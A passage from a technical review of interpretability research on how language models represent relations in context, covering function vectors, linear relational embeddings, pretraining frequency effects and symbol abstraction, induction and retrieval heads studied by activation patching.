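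Merullo and colleagues tested the vector on nonsense text with no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the repetition leads the model to predict "China". They replaced the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector taken from the Poland prompt. On average, the correct capital rose from about the tenth most likely word to about the third, and it came first in 21% of cases. On the upper-casing task, a vector that turned "brown" into "Brown" put the right word first in 54% of cases. On past tenses, a vector taken from "abolish" and "abolished" did so in only 8% of cases. But it promoted irregular past tenses about as much as regular ones, so it did more than favour the ending "-ed".

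The method seems to work less well on less familiar facts. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases with world capitals, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to the model learning only weak associations in pretraining between less often mentioned countries and their capitals. In one error, the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. The vectors also had weaker effects on capitals and past tenses in GPT-J, and the team had to choose the layers by hand for each model.

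Merullo and colleagues then put the answer in the prompt, before the question: "The capital of Somalia is Mogadishu. The capital of Poland is Warsaw." Now "Warsaw" became the top word at layer 16, and "Poland" never appeared as an intermediate step. They also removed MLP blocks, starting from the last layers, and compared two nearly identical colour tasks. The model had to turn "brown" in the prompt into "Brown" in the first task but could copy "brown" unchanged in the second. After they removed 24 MLP blocks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy dropped by 73 points, to 1%, on the first task and by 17 points on the second.

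They conclude that the mechanism serves recall from pretraining memory and plays no apparent role when the answer is in the prompt. This complicates the contrast between abstraction and retrieval, because the retrieval here uses a single vector that is the same for every country. It also limits what anyone can infer from capitals about problems like "iac ilege iac", whose answers are in the prompt, because a model presumably solves those by some other mechanism.

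### Linear relation decoding

Adding one vector is too simple a description for many relations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, also allowed multiplication by a matrix. For a relation r such as "plays the instrument", they approximate the model's computation by

LRE(s) = βW(r)s + b(r).

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, and s is the residual stream in an intermediate layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis". The output approximates the final state from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The matrix W(r) and vector b(r) are the same for every subject.

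Hernandez and colleagues did not train W(r) and b(r) to give correct answers. They derived them from the model itself. Let F be the model's own computation from s to the final state. The derivative of F with respect to s is a matrix that describes how the final state changes when s changes slightly. For eight example subjects, the researchers calculated

W(r) = average of ∂F/∂s,

b(r) = average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s.

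This is the straight-line approximation of a curve, extended to many dimensions. It tends to underestimate the size of the change, so W(r) is multiplied by a constant β greater than 1.

They applied two tests. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula predicts the same first token as the full model. Causality is the share for which the formula can be run backwards to change the answer. To make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the final state o′ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and add

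Δs = W(r)⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the state for Miles Davis, where o is the final state for "trumpet". In practice they use an approximate inverse. The edit counts as a success if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

The tests covered 47 relations, among them facts, common sense, grammar and stereotypes about occupations. Faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half of them, and Hernandez and colleagues count 48% as having a robust linear form. Causality was nearly always higher than faithfulness. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method was faithful more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

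A version of the formula without the matrix, which only adds a vector, was less faithful, so vector addition captures at most part of what the model does. Applying the formula to the subject's initial embedding also worked badly. Earlier layers have to add information about Miles Davis, including the fact that he played the trumpet, before the linear operator can read that fact out. A faithful operator therefore shows that the model holds many facts of one kind in a common format, but not that it works out the object from the relation, because earlier layers have already retrieved the fact about the particular subject.

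Hernandez and colleagues tested the operator with misleading prompts. Each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's first choice was the true answer 2% of the time. The operator, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer first 54% of the time, so the stored fact could often still be read when the model didn't output it.

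It is also hard to tell whether an operator encodes a country's capital or just the city most closely linked to it, since for many countries these are the same. Hernandez and colleagues compare each operator with random guessing, which accounts for relations that have only a few possible answers. But distinguishing a relation from a coarser property requires two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer, such as a person's mother and a person's father. If the operator for mothers predicted fathers just as well, it would encode something like "parent" or "close relative".

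### Frequency in pretraining text

If linear operators depend on familiarity, they should work better for relations whose pairs often occur together in pretraining. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, across about two trillion tokens. They then fitted operators for about two dozen factual relations at eight points during training.

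The correlation between how often a relation's pairs occurred together on average and its causality score was 0.82. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59), which suggests that how often the two names occur together matters more than how common each one is. Relations reliably scored above 0.9 once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in training this happened. For the most common relations, good operators had already formed after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total.

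The correlation that Merullo and colleagues found is the clearest evidence that familiarity matters to these circuits, but it has two possible explanations. The operator may summarise many memorised pairs, in which case more pairs make a better summary. Alternatively, a network may need many examples to learn any relation, including an abstract one. Both explanations predict the correlation, and the researchers did not alter the training data to test for a causal effect.

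Stars and their constellations are an exception. They occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B, given five examples, named the right constellation 84% of the time. The causality score was only 44%, so the model can answer accurately without one linear operator that covers the relation. It may have used a more complicated general mechanism, or something closer to separate stored pairs. Either way, the model's mechanism seems to be more general across fillers for more familiar relations, so high frequency alone is not a sign of rote memory.

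### Causal effect and invariance

Todd and colleagues selected attention heads for their effect on the answer, but heads selected this way may represent the same relation differently on different prompts. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested for this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and translation, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

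If a function vector encoded only "antonym", it should be about the same in all three formats. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions) between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They then used representational similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs group by relation regardless of format, and they call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. These heads were largely different from the ones selected for function vectors, with at most four of the top 20 in common in any model.

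To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation. One prompt ended with "salty", and without intervention Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for "antonym".

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
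| Open-ended English questions | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended French questions | "su", as in the French "sucré", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vectors carried the language and layout of their source prompts along with the relation. Across all the relations, they still had larger effects when the source and target formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors were also weak when the prompt contained no examples. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), reported accuracy of about 58% with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors without examples, again in the 70B model. The researchers suggest that function vectors may be needed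 to start a task, whereas concept vectors can strengthen one already in the prompt. They leave open whether concept vectors normally contribute to the answer or belong to a backup circuit.

These results suggest that a function vector is more like a representation of a relation in a particular kind of prompt than the model's general representation of that relation, which was the natural interpretation in 2023. Other work since then has connected the heads involved to simpler and more abstract mechanisms. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads develop into function-vector heads during training, and Yang and colleagues reported that function-vector heads overlap with heads they found using random tokens.

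However, independence of format is a different requirement from independence of content. The prompts used to build a function vector contain many different fillers, and Todd and colleagues showed that the vector also works on fillers outside those prompts. The vector can therefore generalize across fillers but still depend on the layout of the question. Opiełka and colleagues show that researchers should not assume that the component with the largest causal effect is also the most abstract.

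The 2025 paper also reports a negative result for "previous" and "next". The researchers tested each relation in three tasks. One used neighbouring items in a familiar list, such as Monday and Tuesday. The other two used rows of letters or words, with the answer just before or after an asterisk. The researchers then scored how well each attention head's outputs grouped by relation across tasks. No head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next", whereas the best head for verbal relations such as "antonym" scored 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly. Opiełka and colleagues infer that it solved the tasks by separate strategies.

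That inference is reasonable but not secure. Their method detects only linear structure, they tested only two Llama models, and the 2026 paper does not include "previous" and "next" among its seven relations. The tasks also differ more from each other than the formats of the antonym task do. Tuesday follows Monday in a list that the model has to recall, while the word after an asterisk is next to it in the text, and a model could handle both well without representing them alike.

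### What familiar relations can establish

In experiments on many familiar relations, one vector works on many held-out pairs, so separately stored pairs can't be the whole explanation. This is the best argument against the claim that such circuits reflect only memory.

The reply has a limit, because the pairs were held out only from the construction of the vector. Nearly all of them were probably in the pretraining text. The usual method also ensures that the model already has the answers, since Todd and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues both discarded queries that the model got wrong. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples that GPT-J answered correctly. This filter is sensible for studying how a model recalls facts, since nobody can trace the recall of a missing fact. But it removes the unfamiliar cases, so the results cannot show what happens with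 unfamiliar fillers.

The vector could instead be selecting a routine the model has already stored, which would fully explain the findings. The results with shuffled answers support this explanation. When "France" is paired with "Tokyo" and "Japan" with "Rome", no example illustrates the relation, yet GPT-J answered 39% of the queries correctly and Llama 2 70B answered 52%, compared with 6% and 8% when there were no examples. The models must have recognised the task partly from the kind of answers in the prompt. For capitalising and plurals, the form of the answers is enough to identify the task. Correct pairs did help further, since the test used only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten correct examples. These pairs may have helped the models infer the relation, or only choose more reliably between routines they already had.

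Defenders of these circuits can fairly respond that retrieval alone does not count against them, since even a model that applies the relation has to recall "Tokyo". The mechanism that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick describe is therefore compatible with relational abstraction. So is the influence of frequency, because a model cannot use a relation to produce a fact it has not stored. The disagreement is about whether the model constructs the code for the relation from the examples or selects it from those it learned in pretraining.

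Under both accounts, a vector for a familiar relation should transfer to new pairs, work in unrelated text and fail where a fact is weakly stored. The strongest sign of construction is the arithmetic with function vectors, which combined vectors for simpler tasks into a working vector for a more complex one. But the researchers combined the vectors themselves, the simpler tasks were all familiar, and the method failed for opposites and translation. Testing whether a model can also form a code for a relation it did not learn in pretraining requires a relation for which it has no stored routine.

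## Circuits found with arbitrary tokens

Randomly chosen tokens avoid the familiar pairs that limited the experiments on capitals and antonyms. Yang and colleagues used such tokens to look for the circuit that solves problems like "iac ilege iac". They report that some attention heads convert tokens into codes for their roles, others predict the next role, and others fetch the token that fills it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested whether the code for the rule still works after being moved between prompts that share no tokens.

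Most of the evidence comes from Llama-3.1 70B, which answered 95% of 2,000 two-example prompts correctly. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues studied only this model and measured causal effects on 20 prompts. In the extended version, they used 200 prompts and added twelve models, two tasks and a test of whether the role code carries over to new tokens, so some figures differ slightly between the two versions.

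### Three kinds of attention head

Symbol abstraction heads work in early layers, at the third item of each complete line. In "iac ilege iac", the query at the second "iac" matches the key at the identical first "iac", so the head attends mostly to the first item. The value it copies represents that item's place in the line, not its token. The third item then carries a code that means "same as the first item", which is role A. In "ilege iac iac", the third item matches the second, so it carries the code for role B. Because the head uses the tokens only to find a match, "ptest yi ptest" should produce the same code as "iac ilege iac".

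This hypothesis comes from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose designers made the attention values independent of the tokens. Yang and colleagues propose that ordinary pretraining can produce heads that behave similarly.

Symbolic induction heads work in middle layers, at the last caret in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They attend to the third items of the complete lines and collect their role codes. If both codes are for role A, the heads predict that the next item will also have role A. They predict only a role, unlike ordinary induction heads, which predict the next token.

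At the same caret, retrieval heads in later layers use the predicted role as a query, find the item with that role in the last line, and copy its token. In "ks ixe", role A leads them to "ks". They take the token from the prompt, not from pretraining memory. Yang and colleagues describe the role as a pointer because it identifies where the answer is without containing it.

The last step works only if the model has bound role A to "ks", so that a query for the role can find the token. Yang and colleagues assume that the model binds them by adding a code to the residual stream at each item's position. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had found that language models use a similar mechanism to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity.

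### Paired prompts and the causal mediation score

Yang and colleagues used the two prompts of the role experiment to find both symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads, patching at different positions for each type. These prompts have the same answer in different roles. To find retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule but different answers.

| Heads sought | Activations come from | Position of the patch | Expected change in the ABA prompt ending "ks ixe" |
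|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | The ABB prompt ending "ixe ks" | Third item of each complete line | "ks" to "ixe" |
| Symbolic induction | The ABB prompt ending "ixe ks" | Last caret | "ks" to "ixe" |
| Retrieval | An ABA prompt ending "ixe ks" | Last caret | "ks" to "ixe" |

Both patches should make the model answer "ixe". Patching the role makes the model retrieve the filler of role B, which is "ixe". Patching the token replaces "ks" with the answer to the other prompt, which is also "ixe". A head that carries only the role should not respond to the patch that changes only tokens, and a head that carries only the answer should not respond to the patch that changes only the rule.

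The causal mediation score for a head is

s = [f(c\*, y\*) − f(c\*, y)] − [f(c, y\*) − f(c, y)].

Here f(c, y) is the logit of answer y on prompt c, and c\* is the same prompt with the head patched. The correct answer is y, and y\* is the answer expected if the patch works. A positive score means the patch moved the logits towards the expected answer.

In the earlier illustration with invented logits, head X scored 6.5 and head Y scored 0.2 when their activations came from the ABB prompt. The same two heads can now receive activations from the ABA prompt with the swapped ending:

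| Run on the ABA prompt | Logit of "ks" | Logit of "ixe" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 14.0 | 9.0 | |
| Head X patched | 14.1 | 9.0 | (9.0 − 14.1) − (9.0 − 14.0) = −0.1 |
| Head Y patched | 10.5 | 11.5 | (11.5 − 10.5) − (9.0 − 14.0) = 6.0 |

Head Y carries the token, as a retrieval head should. Head X carries the role, since it affects the answer only when the rule changes.

Real scores are much smaller. The highest in Llama-3.1 70B were about 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and about 1 for the other two kinds. Wessel reports that Yang and colleagues kept only prompt pairs on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. The correct answer's logit is then at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 above any other, so a shift of 1 is not enough to change the answer. Each head pushes the model towards the expected answer, but it takes several heads to produce that answer.

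To decide which scores were too high to be chance, Yang and colleagues randomly swapped the patched and unpatched values 5,000 times. They counted a head as significant if its score exceeded a threshold set so that the probability of even one head passing it by chance was less than 5%. Few heads were significant, the three kinds hardly overlapped, and they appeared in the predicted order. Changing the rule had an effect first in early layers, at the third items of the examples, and then in middle layers at the last caret. Changing the token had its effect in later layers.

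At the third item of a complete line, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under the ABA rule and to the second under ABB, as the hypothesis predicts. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first, so the heads seem to benefit from an earlier example.

### Roles and tokens in the heads' outputs

Yang and colleagues tested whether the code for a role is the same for different fragments by applying representational similarity analysis to prompts built from 40 sets of tokens. Each set provided four prompts, arranged so that the same token appeared in both roles. The table shows how well the similarities between the heads' outputs correlated with grouping by role and by token.

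| Heads | Grouping by role | Grouping by token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The queries and values of the retrieval heads fit the idea of a pointer. The queries grouped by role (0.57, versus 0.06 by token), and the values the heads copied grouped by token (0.55, versus 0.07 by role).

Yang and colleagues considered two ways symbolic induction heads might find the relevant item in an earlier line. The heads could find it by the role that precedes it, as an ordinary induction head finds an item by the preceding token, or by its place in the line. The ABA and ABB rules cannot distinguish between the two because the third item always follows role B, so the researchers used the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. Queries and keys correlated at 0.63 and 0.73 with place in the line, but only at 0.33 and 0.29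 with the preceding role. The heads thus seem to find the relevant item mainly by its place, so the model may still be copying by column.

The outputs of both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were somewhat more similar when the token was the same, so they retained traces of it. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the model probably only approximates the three-stage procedure. They suggested that this approximation might explain some content effects, in which the subject matter changes how well a model reasons even when the logical form stays the same.

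The reply in the extended version is that a head's output vector has many dimensions, and some of them may encode the role while others encode the token. Such a set of dimensions is called a subspace. In an invented two-dimensional case, "ks" and "dal" in role A might produce (3, 0.2) and (3, 0.7). The vectors differ, but they share the first number, which encodes the role.

Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the role from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% accurate for symbolic induction heads. A probe that relied on particular tokens would have failed this test. This is strong evidence that part of the heads' output represents the role independently of the tokens, as the condition on representation requires.

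It is weaker evidence about cause, because later layers may also use the dimensions that contain the token. The role code is related to performance, however. The outputs of symbolic induction heads correlated with grouping by role at 0.63 when the model answered correctly and 0.49 when it answered wrongly. The difference was smaller for symbol abstraction heads, at 0.52 and 0.47.

However, a model can also lose accuracy while the pattern remains fully decodable. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of ordinary words or symbols in patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Removing 130 heads whose attention favoured repeated items lowered Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points. A classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later heads, so correct answers evidently depend on more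 than a decodable code for the pattern.

### Ablation and the link to function vectors

Yang and colleagues then ablated heads one after another, starting with the highest scores. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, the model kept working until almost none were left. The model's performance therefore depends on the heads that the patching experiments identified, but ablation alone does not show that these heads perform the functions they are named for.

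Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Researchers identify ordinary induction heads by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring how strongly each head attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. This measure correlated at only 0.11 with symbolic induction scores.

The correlation with function-vector heads was much higher, at 0.86 (0.82 in the first version). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. If so, the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found for antonyms and capitals might also come from heads that work with codes for roles.

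However, Yang and colleagues calculated the function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation shows only that symbolic induction heads carry the function vector for this task. It is not direct evidence about the heads that carry the vector for antonyms. A high correlation is also less surprising when both scores measure how much a head's output at the last caret affects the same task.

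Yang and colleagues also calculated function-vector scores at the third item of each example instead of at the last caret. These scores correlated at 0.47 with symbol abstraction and 0.06 with symbolic induction. They infer that symbol abstraction heads extract the rule from each example and symbolic induction heads combine the results.

Prompt layout also limits the comparison, because function vectors change with the format of the question. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, they again identified the function-vector heads rather than the heads with the most consistent code across formats. Yang and colleagues always separated the items in the ABA task with carets, so a code that works for any filler might still depend on that layout.

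Pinier and colleagues found a similar split with abstract patterns across 17 models. Removing the heads with the largest causal effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. Removing the heads that encoded the pattern most consistently across languages, symbols and question types lowered it by up to 20.7 points more than removing random heads. Both sets mattered in every model, but the most abstract heads were not the ones the models depended on most.

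### Thirteen models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on four sizes of GPT-2, three of Gemma-2, four of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama-3.1, using ten examples instead of two. With ten examples, every model except the GPT-2 ones solved almost all the problems. All the successful models had significant heads of each kind, arranged in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly, with very few symbol abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for ABB.

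Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the circuit supports abstract reasoning, since the models that lacked part of it also lacked the ability. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-2 is older and smaller than most of the other models and was trained on different data, and these differences could also explain its poor performance.

The GPT-2 models also had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval. If role codes come from symbol abstraction heads, it is unclear what input these symbolic induction heads used. The models may have produced role codes in some other way, or a head may be able to pass the test for symbolic induction without using them. Conversely, Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that small transformers trained only on this kind of task develop symbol abstraction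 heads but use a rotation of the residual stream in place of symbolic induction and retrieval heads.

### Letter strings, antonyms and synonyms

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two tasks that, unlike the ABA task, need knowledge from pretraining.

One set of problems used letter strings. In successor problems, the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet, so [i j k] becomes [i j l]. In predecessor problems, the first letter moves one step back, so [j k l] becomes [i k l]. The two resulting strings have the same first and last letters, so a researcher can change the rule at those letters without changing the tokens. Given two examples, the model solved 99.2% of successor problems and 82.0% of predecessor problems. If patching moves the predecessor rule into a successor problem about [w x y], the answer should change from [w x z] to [v x y].

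A retrieval head cannot supply the "z" if the prompt contains only "y". Yang and colleagues found that the MLP blocks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. This suggests that the heads fetch "y" from the prompt and the MLP blocks then turn it into "z", using what the model learned about the alphabet. That step would be similar to the one Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found for capitals.

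The other task used antonyms and synonyms. The researchers paired problems with the same answer, such as "energetic : idle" for antonyms and "lazy : idle" for synonyms. They scored the model by whether it preferred the right word to the word the other relation would give, so chance was 50%. Llama-3.1 70B reached 88.4% on antonyms and 77.0% on synonyms. Moving the synonym relation into the antonym problem should change the answer from "idle" to "active", the synonym of "energetic".

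In both tasks, Yang and colleagues again found significant heads of all three kinds, in early, middle and later layers respectively, but these were often different heads from those in the ABA task. The table shows how the heads' scores correlated between rules and between tasks.

| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
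| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Antonyms and synonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB task and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms/synonyms and letter strings | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Antonyms/synonyms and ABA/ABB task | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The ABA task and letter strings have a fair amount in common. Wessel's results for Gemma 2-2B support this, since one head ranked highest for symbolic induction in both tasks and another for retrieval, although the top symbol abstraction heads differed. Antonyms and synonyms have much less in common with the other tasks. Their symbolic induction scores correlate moderately with those of the other tasks, but their symbol abstraction and retrieval scores have almost no correlation or a slightly negative one.

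Yang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same general strategy for all three tasks, with some heads specialised for particular relations. They also note in their conference slides that different tasks may involve different attention heads. This interpretation is reasonable, but the correlation of −0.63 between antonyms and synonyms needs explaining. If the same heads carried whichever relation the examples showed, they should have scored highly for both.

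One possible explanation is that some of these heads respond to the query word regardless of the relation. Suppose a head promotes words similar in meaning to the query. It promotes "active" in the antonym prompt, where the query is "energetic", and "idle" in the synonym prompt, where the query is "lazy". The expected answer after a successful patch is "active" in both directions. Copying the head's output from the antonym prompt into the synonym prompt gives a positive score, even though the head carries no information about the relation. Copying in the other direction gives a negative score of about the same size. Many heads like this would produce a negative correlation between the two scores.

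The same effect could occur in the ABA task, but there Yang and colleagues averaged the scores from both directions, which would largely cancel it out. They reported antonyms and synonyms separately because the scores disagreed. Some of the heads that passed the test for symbolic induction on these relations may therefore be carrying content. Nobody has shown this, but researchers could test it by keeping the query word the same and changing only the examples.

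The order of the stages is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Any transformer that learns a task from examples has to process the examples, move information about them to the last position, and produce a token there. Patching would probably show early effects at the examples and later effects at the last position whether the model had constructed a relation or had merely recognised a stored task such as "give the opposite". For letter strings and word meanings, Yang and colleagues ran patching experiments but not the ablations or the probe with new tokens, which would provide more evidence about the code itself.

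The strongest evidence for content independence is therefore for the ABA and ABB rules. For antonyms, the shared sequence of stages makes a similar mechanism plausible, but researchers would have to show separately that its role codes are independent of the words. The same goes for capitals, which Yang and colleagues did not test. If the circuit for antonyms depended on particular words, this would not count against the content independence of the circuit for "iac ilege iac", because the two circuits involve largely different symbol abstraction and retrieval heads.

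### Patching between prompts with no tokens in common

Wessel studied how the circuit changes as the prompt gains examples, using Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. These models are small enough to make many mistakes when they have only one example. Gemma 2-2B answered 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example and about 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their causal mediation scores rose up to eightfold.

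This let Wessel patch activations from a prompt with ten examples, called the donor, into a target prompt with only one. A matched donor has the same rule and tokens as the target, while a shuffled donor has the same rule but entirely different tokens. The table gives accuracy on 200 prompts per rule when Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads. The last column is the gain from the shuffled donor as a percentage of the gain from the matched one.

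| Model | Rule | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | ABA | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | ABB | 66.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% | 91% |
| Gemma 2-2B | ABA | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Gemma 2-2B | ABB | 57.0% | 84.0% | 78.0% | 78% |
| Qwen 3-4B | ABA | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |
| Qwen 3-4B | ABB | 55.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% | 44% |

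Patching from a shuffled donor adds a causal test on new fillers, which the original role experiment lacked. In Llama 3.1-8B, it worked as well as patching from a matched donor. In the other two models, part of the effect depended on shared tokens.

Wessel also used targets with no examples, such as "ks ixe" followed by a gap. These prompts don't indicate a rule, so it has to come from the donor. In Llama 3.1-8B, shuffled ABA donors raised the share of role A answers from 2.5% to 38.5%, and shuffled ABB donors raised that of role B answers from 1% to 38%. Matched donors did no better. These results meet the causal condition more directly, because the donor's rule determined which of the target's own tokens became more likely.

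Wessel then tested function vectors in Gemma 2-2B. For each rule, Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many ten-example prompts, which removes most of the information about particular tokens, and summed the averages into one vector. Wessel then multiplied this vector by 25 and added it at layer 12 to prompts without examples. In some runs, Wessel also ablated either the seven symbolic induction heads or the nine retrieval heads.

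| Intervention | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Vector added | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads ablated | 13.0% | 28.5% |

Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.5% or less. The function vector could replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA, but it was of little use without the retrieval heads. The three-stage account predicts this if the vector specifies a role and the retrieval heads find its filler. Without the multiplication, however, the vector raised ABA accuracy only to 2%, so the experiment shows what later layers can do with a strong signal, but not necessarily what they do in normal use.

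Wessel concludes that the circuit exists in the weights before the model sees any examples, and that the examples only strengthen the signal passing through it. This fits well with the idea of a stored task. The code can be independent of the fillers even if the model selects the rule from those it learned in pretraining.

### The matched-against-shuffled ratio

The share of the gain that survives a change of tokens can serve as a graded measure of content independence:

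R = (shuffled − baseline) / (matched − baseline),

where each term is the model's accuracy under that condition and the baseline is its accuracy with no patch. A value of 1 means that the patch works equally well whether or not the prompts share tokens. A value of 0 means that it works only when they do. For the ABA rule with one example, R is 1.00 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.69 for Gemma 2-2B and 0.52 for Qwen 3-4B. This is more informative than calling a circuit abstract or not, and it allows for the traces of token identity that Yang and colleagues found. It also measures whether a code works on new tokens, which a probe cannot do.

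The ratio is reliable only when the matched patch has a large effect. For Qwen 3-4B on ABA prompts without examples, the matched donor raised accuracy only from 0% to 6.5%, and Wessel rightly treats that ratio as uninformative. The ratios are also subject to sampling error, which is about 0.3 either way for Llama 3.1-8B's value of 1.00 if the 200 prompts in each condition are independent samples. But Llama's other three ratios, for ABB and for prompts without examples, lie between 0.91 and 1.09, so a true value as low as Gemma's 0.69 is unlikely.

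A control with random heads is also necessary. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching random heads from a ten-example donor raised accuracy by 7 points on ABA prompts with one example. Patching the symbolic induction heads raised it by 23.5 points, so some of that gain was not specific to those heads.

A low ratio can occur even when the code for the rule does not depend on content. A matched donor has the same answer as the target, so any patched head that carries the answer can supply it. In Qwen 3-4B, the head with the highest retrieval score after ten examples was also among the top five for symbolic induction. That head may have raised the matched result and so lowered the ratio. A fairer comparison would use a matched donor that contains the target's examples but ends with a different query. In Gemma 2-2B, the top five retrieval heads and the top five symbolic induction heads do not overlap, so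 this explanation is less likely there.

The ratio is so far available only for these three models, none of which has more than 8 billion parameters. Wessel did not test Llama-3.1 70B, which provided most of the evidence for the three stages. The larger Gemma-2 models, all four Qwen2.5 models and GPT-2 are also missing, so 11 of the 13 models in the original study have no ratio. Wessel also did not run these patching experiments on letter strings or on antonyms and synonyms, where the heads differ most from those in the ABA task.

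## What success on arbitrary tokens leaves open

If a circuit solves "iac ilege iac" for almost any choice of fragments, the model is not relying on stored links between those fragments. But several mechanisms simpler than relational abstraction could explain its success. The model might copy repeated text, or copy from a fixed place in each line. It might depend on embeddings shaped by pretraining, and so fail on a token it had never encountered. Or it might contain several circuits, each working for only some kinds of fragment.

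### Copying

An ordinary induction head is content-independent, but it tracks only which token followed which earlier in the text. After "mor tul ven mor", it makes "tul" more likely, whether "tul" was the capital of "mor", its opposite or the next word in a list.

Some induction heads can also handle complicated patterns of repetition. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from chunks that contained the same random tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". Because "c" comes before "a" in one chunk and before "b" in the other, a head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" cannot predict the next token. Three Qwen2.5 models still learned to predict these sequences, and some induction heads in their later layers attended mainly to tokens from the right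 kind of chunk. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely impaired the largest.

These heads depended on others that carry information forward from preceding tokens. When Saanum and colleagues ablated one of those in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but it could hardly pick out the right chunk. The model's sensitivity to structure therefore came from copying with a better rule for choosing what to copy. Each chunk recurred with the same tokens, so the model never had to apply an order to new ones. The ABA task does require this, since "ks" and "ixe" do not appear in the earlier lines.

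Copying can also make a model's activations look as if they represent a relation. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2024), Park and colleagues arranged 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid unrelated to their meanings. They gave models long random walks on the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models increasingly predicted valid next words, and in plots of the average activation for each word, neighbours on the grid lay close together. They concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the grid, and that this allowed it to predict the next word.

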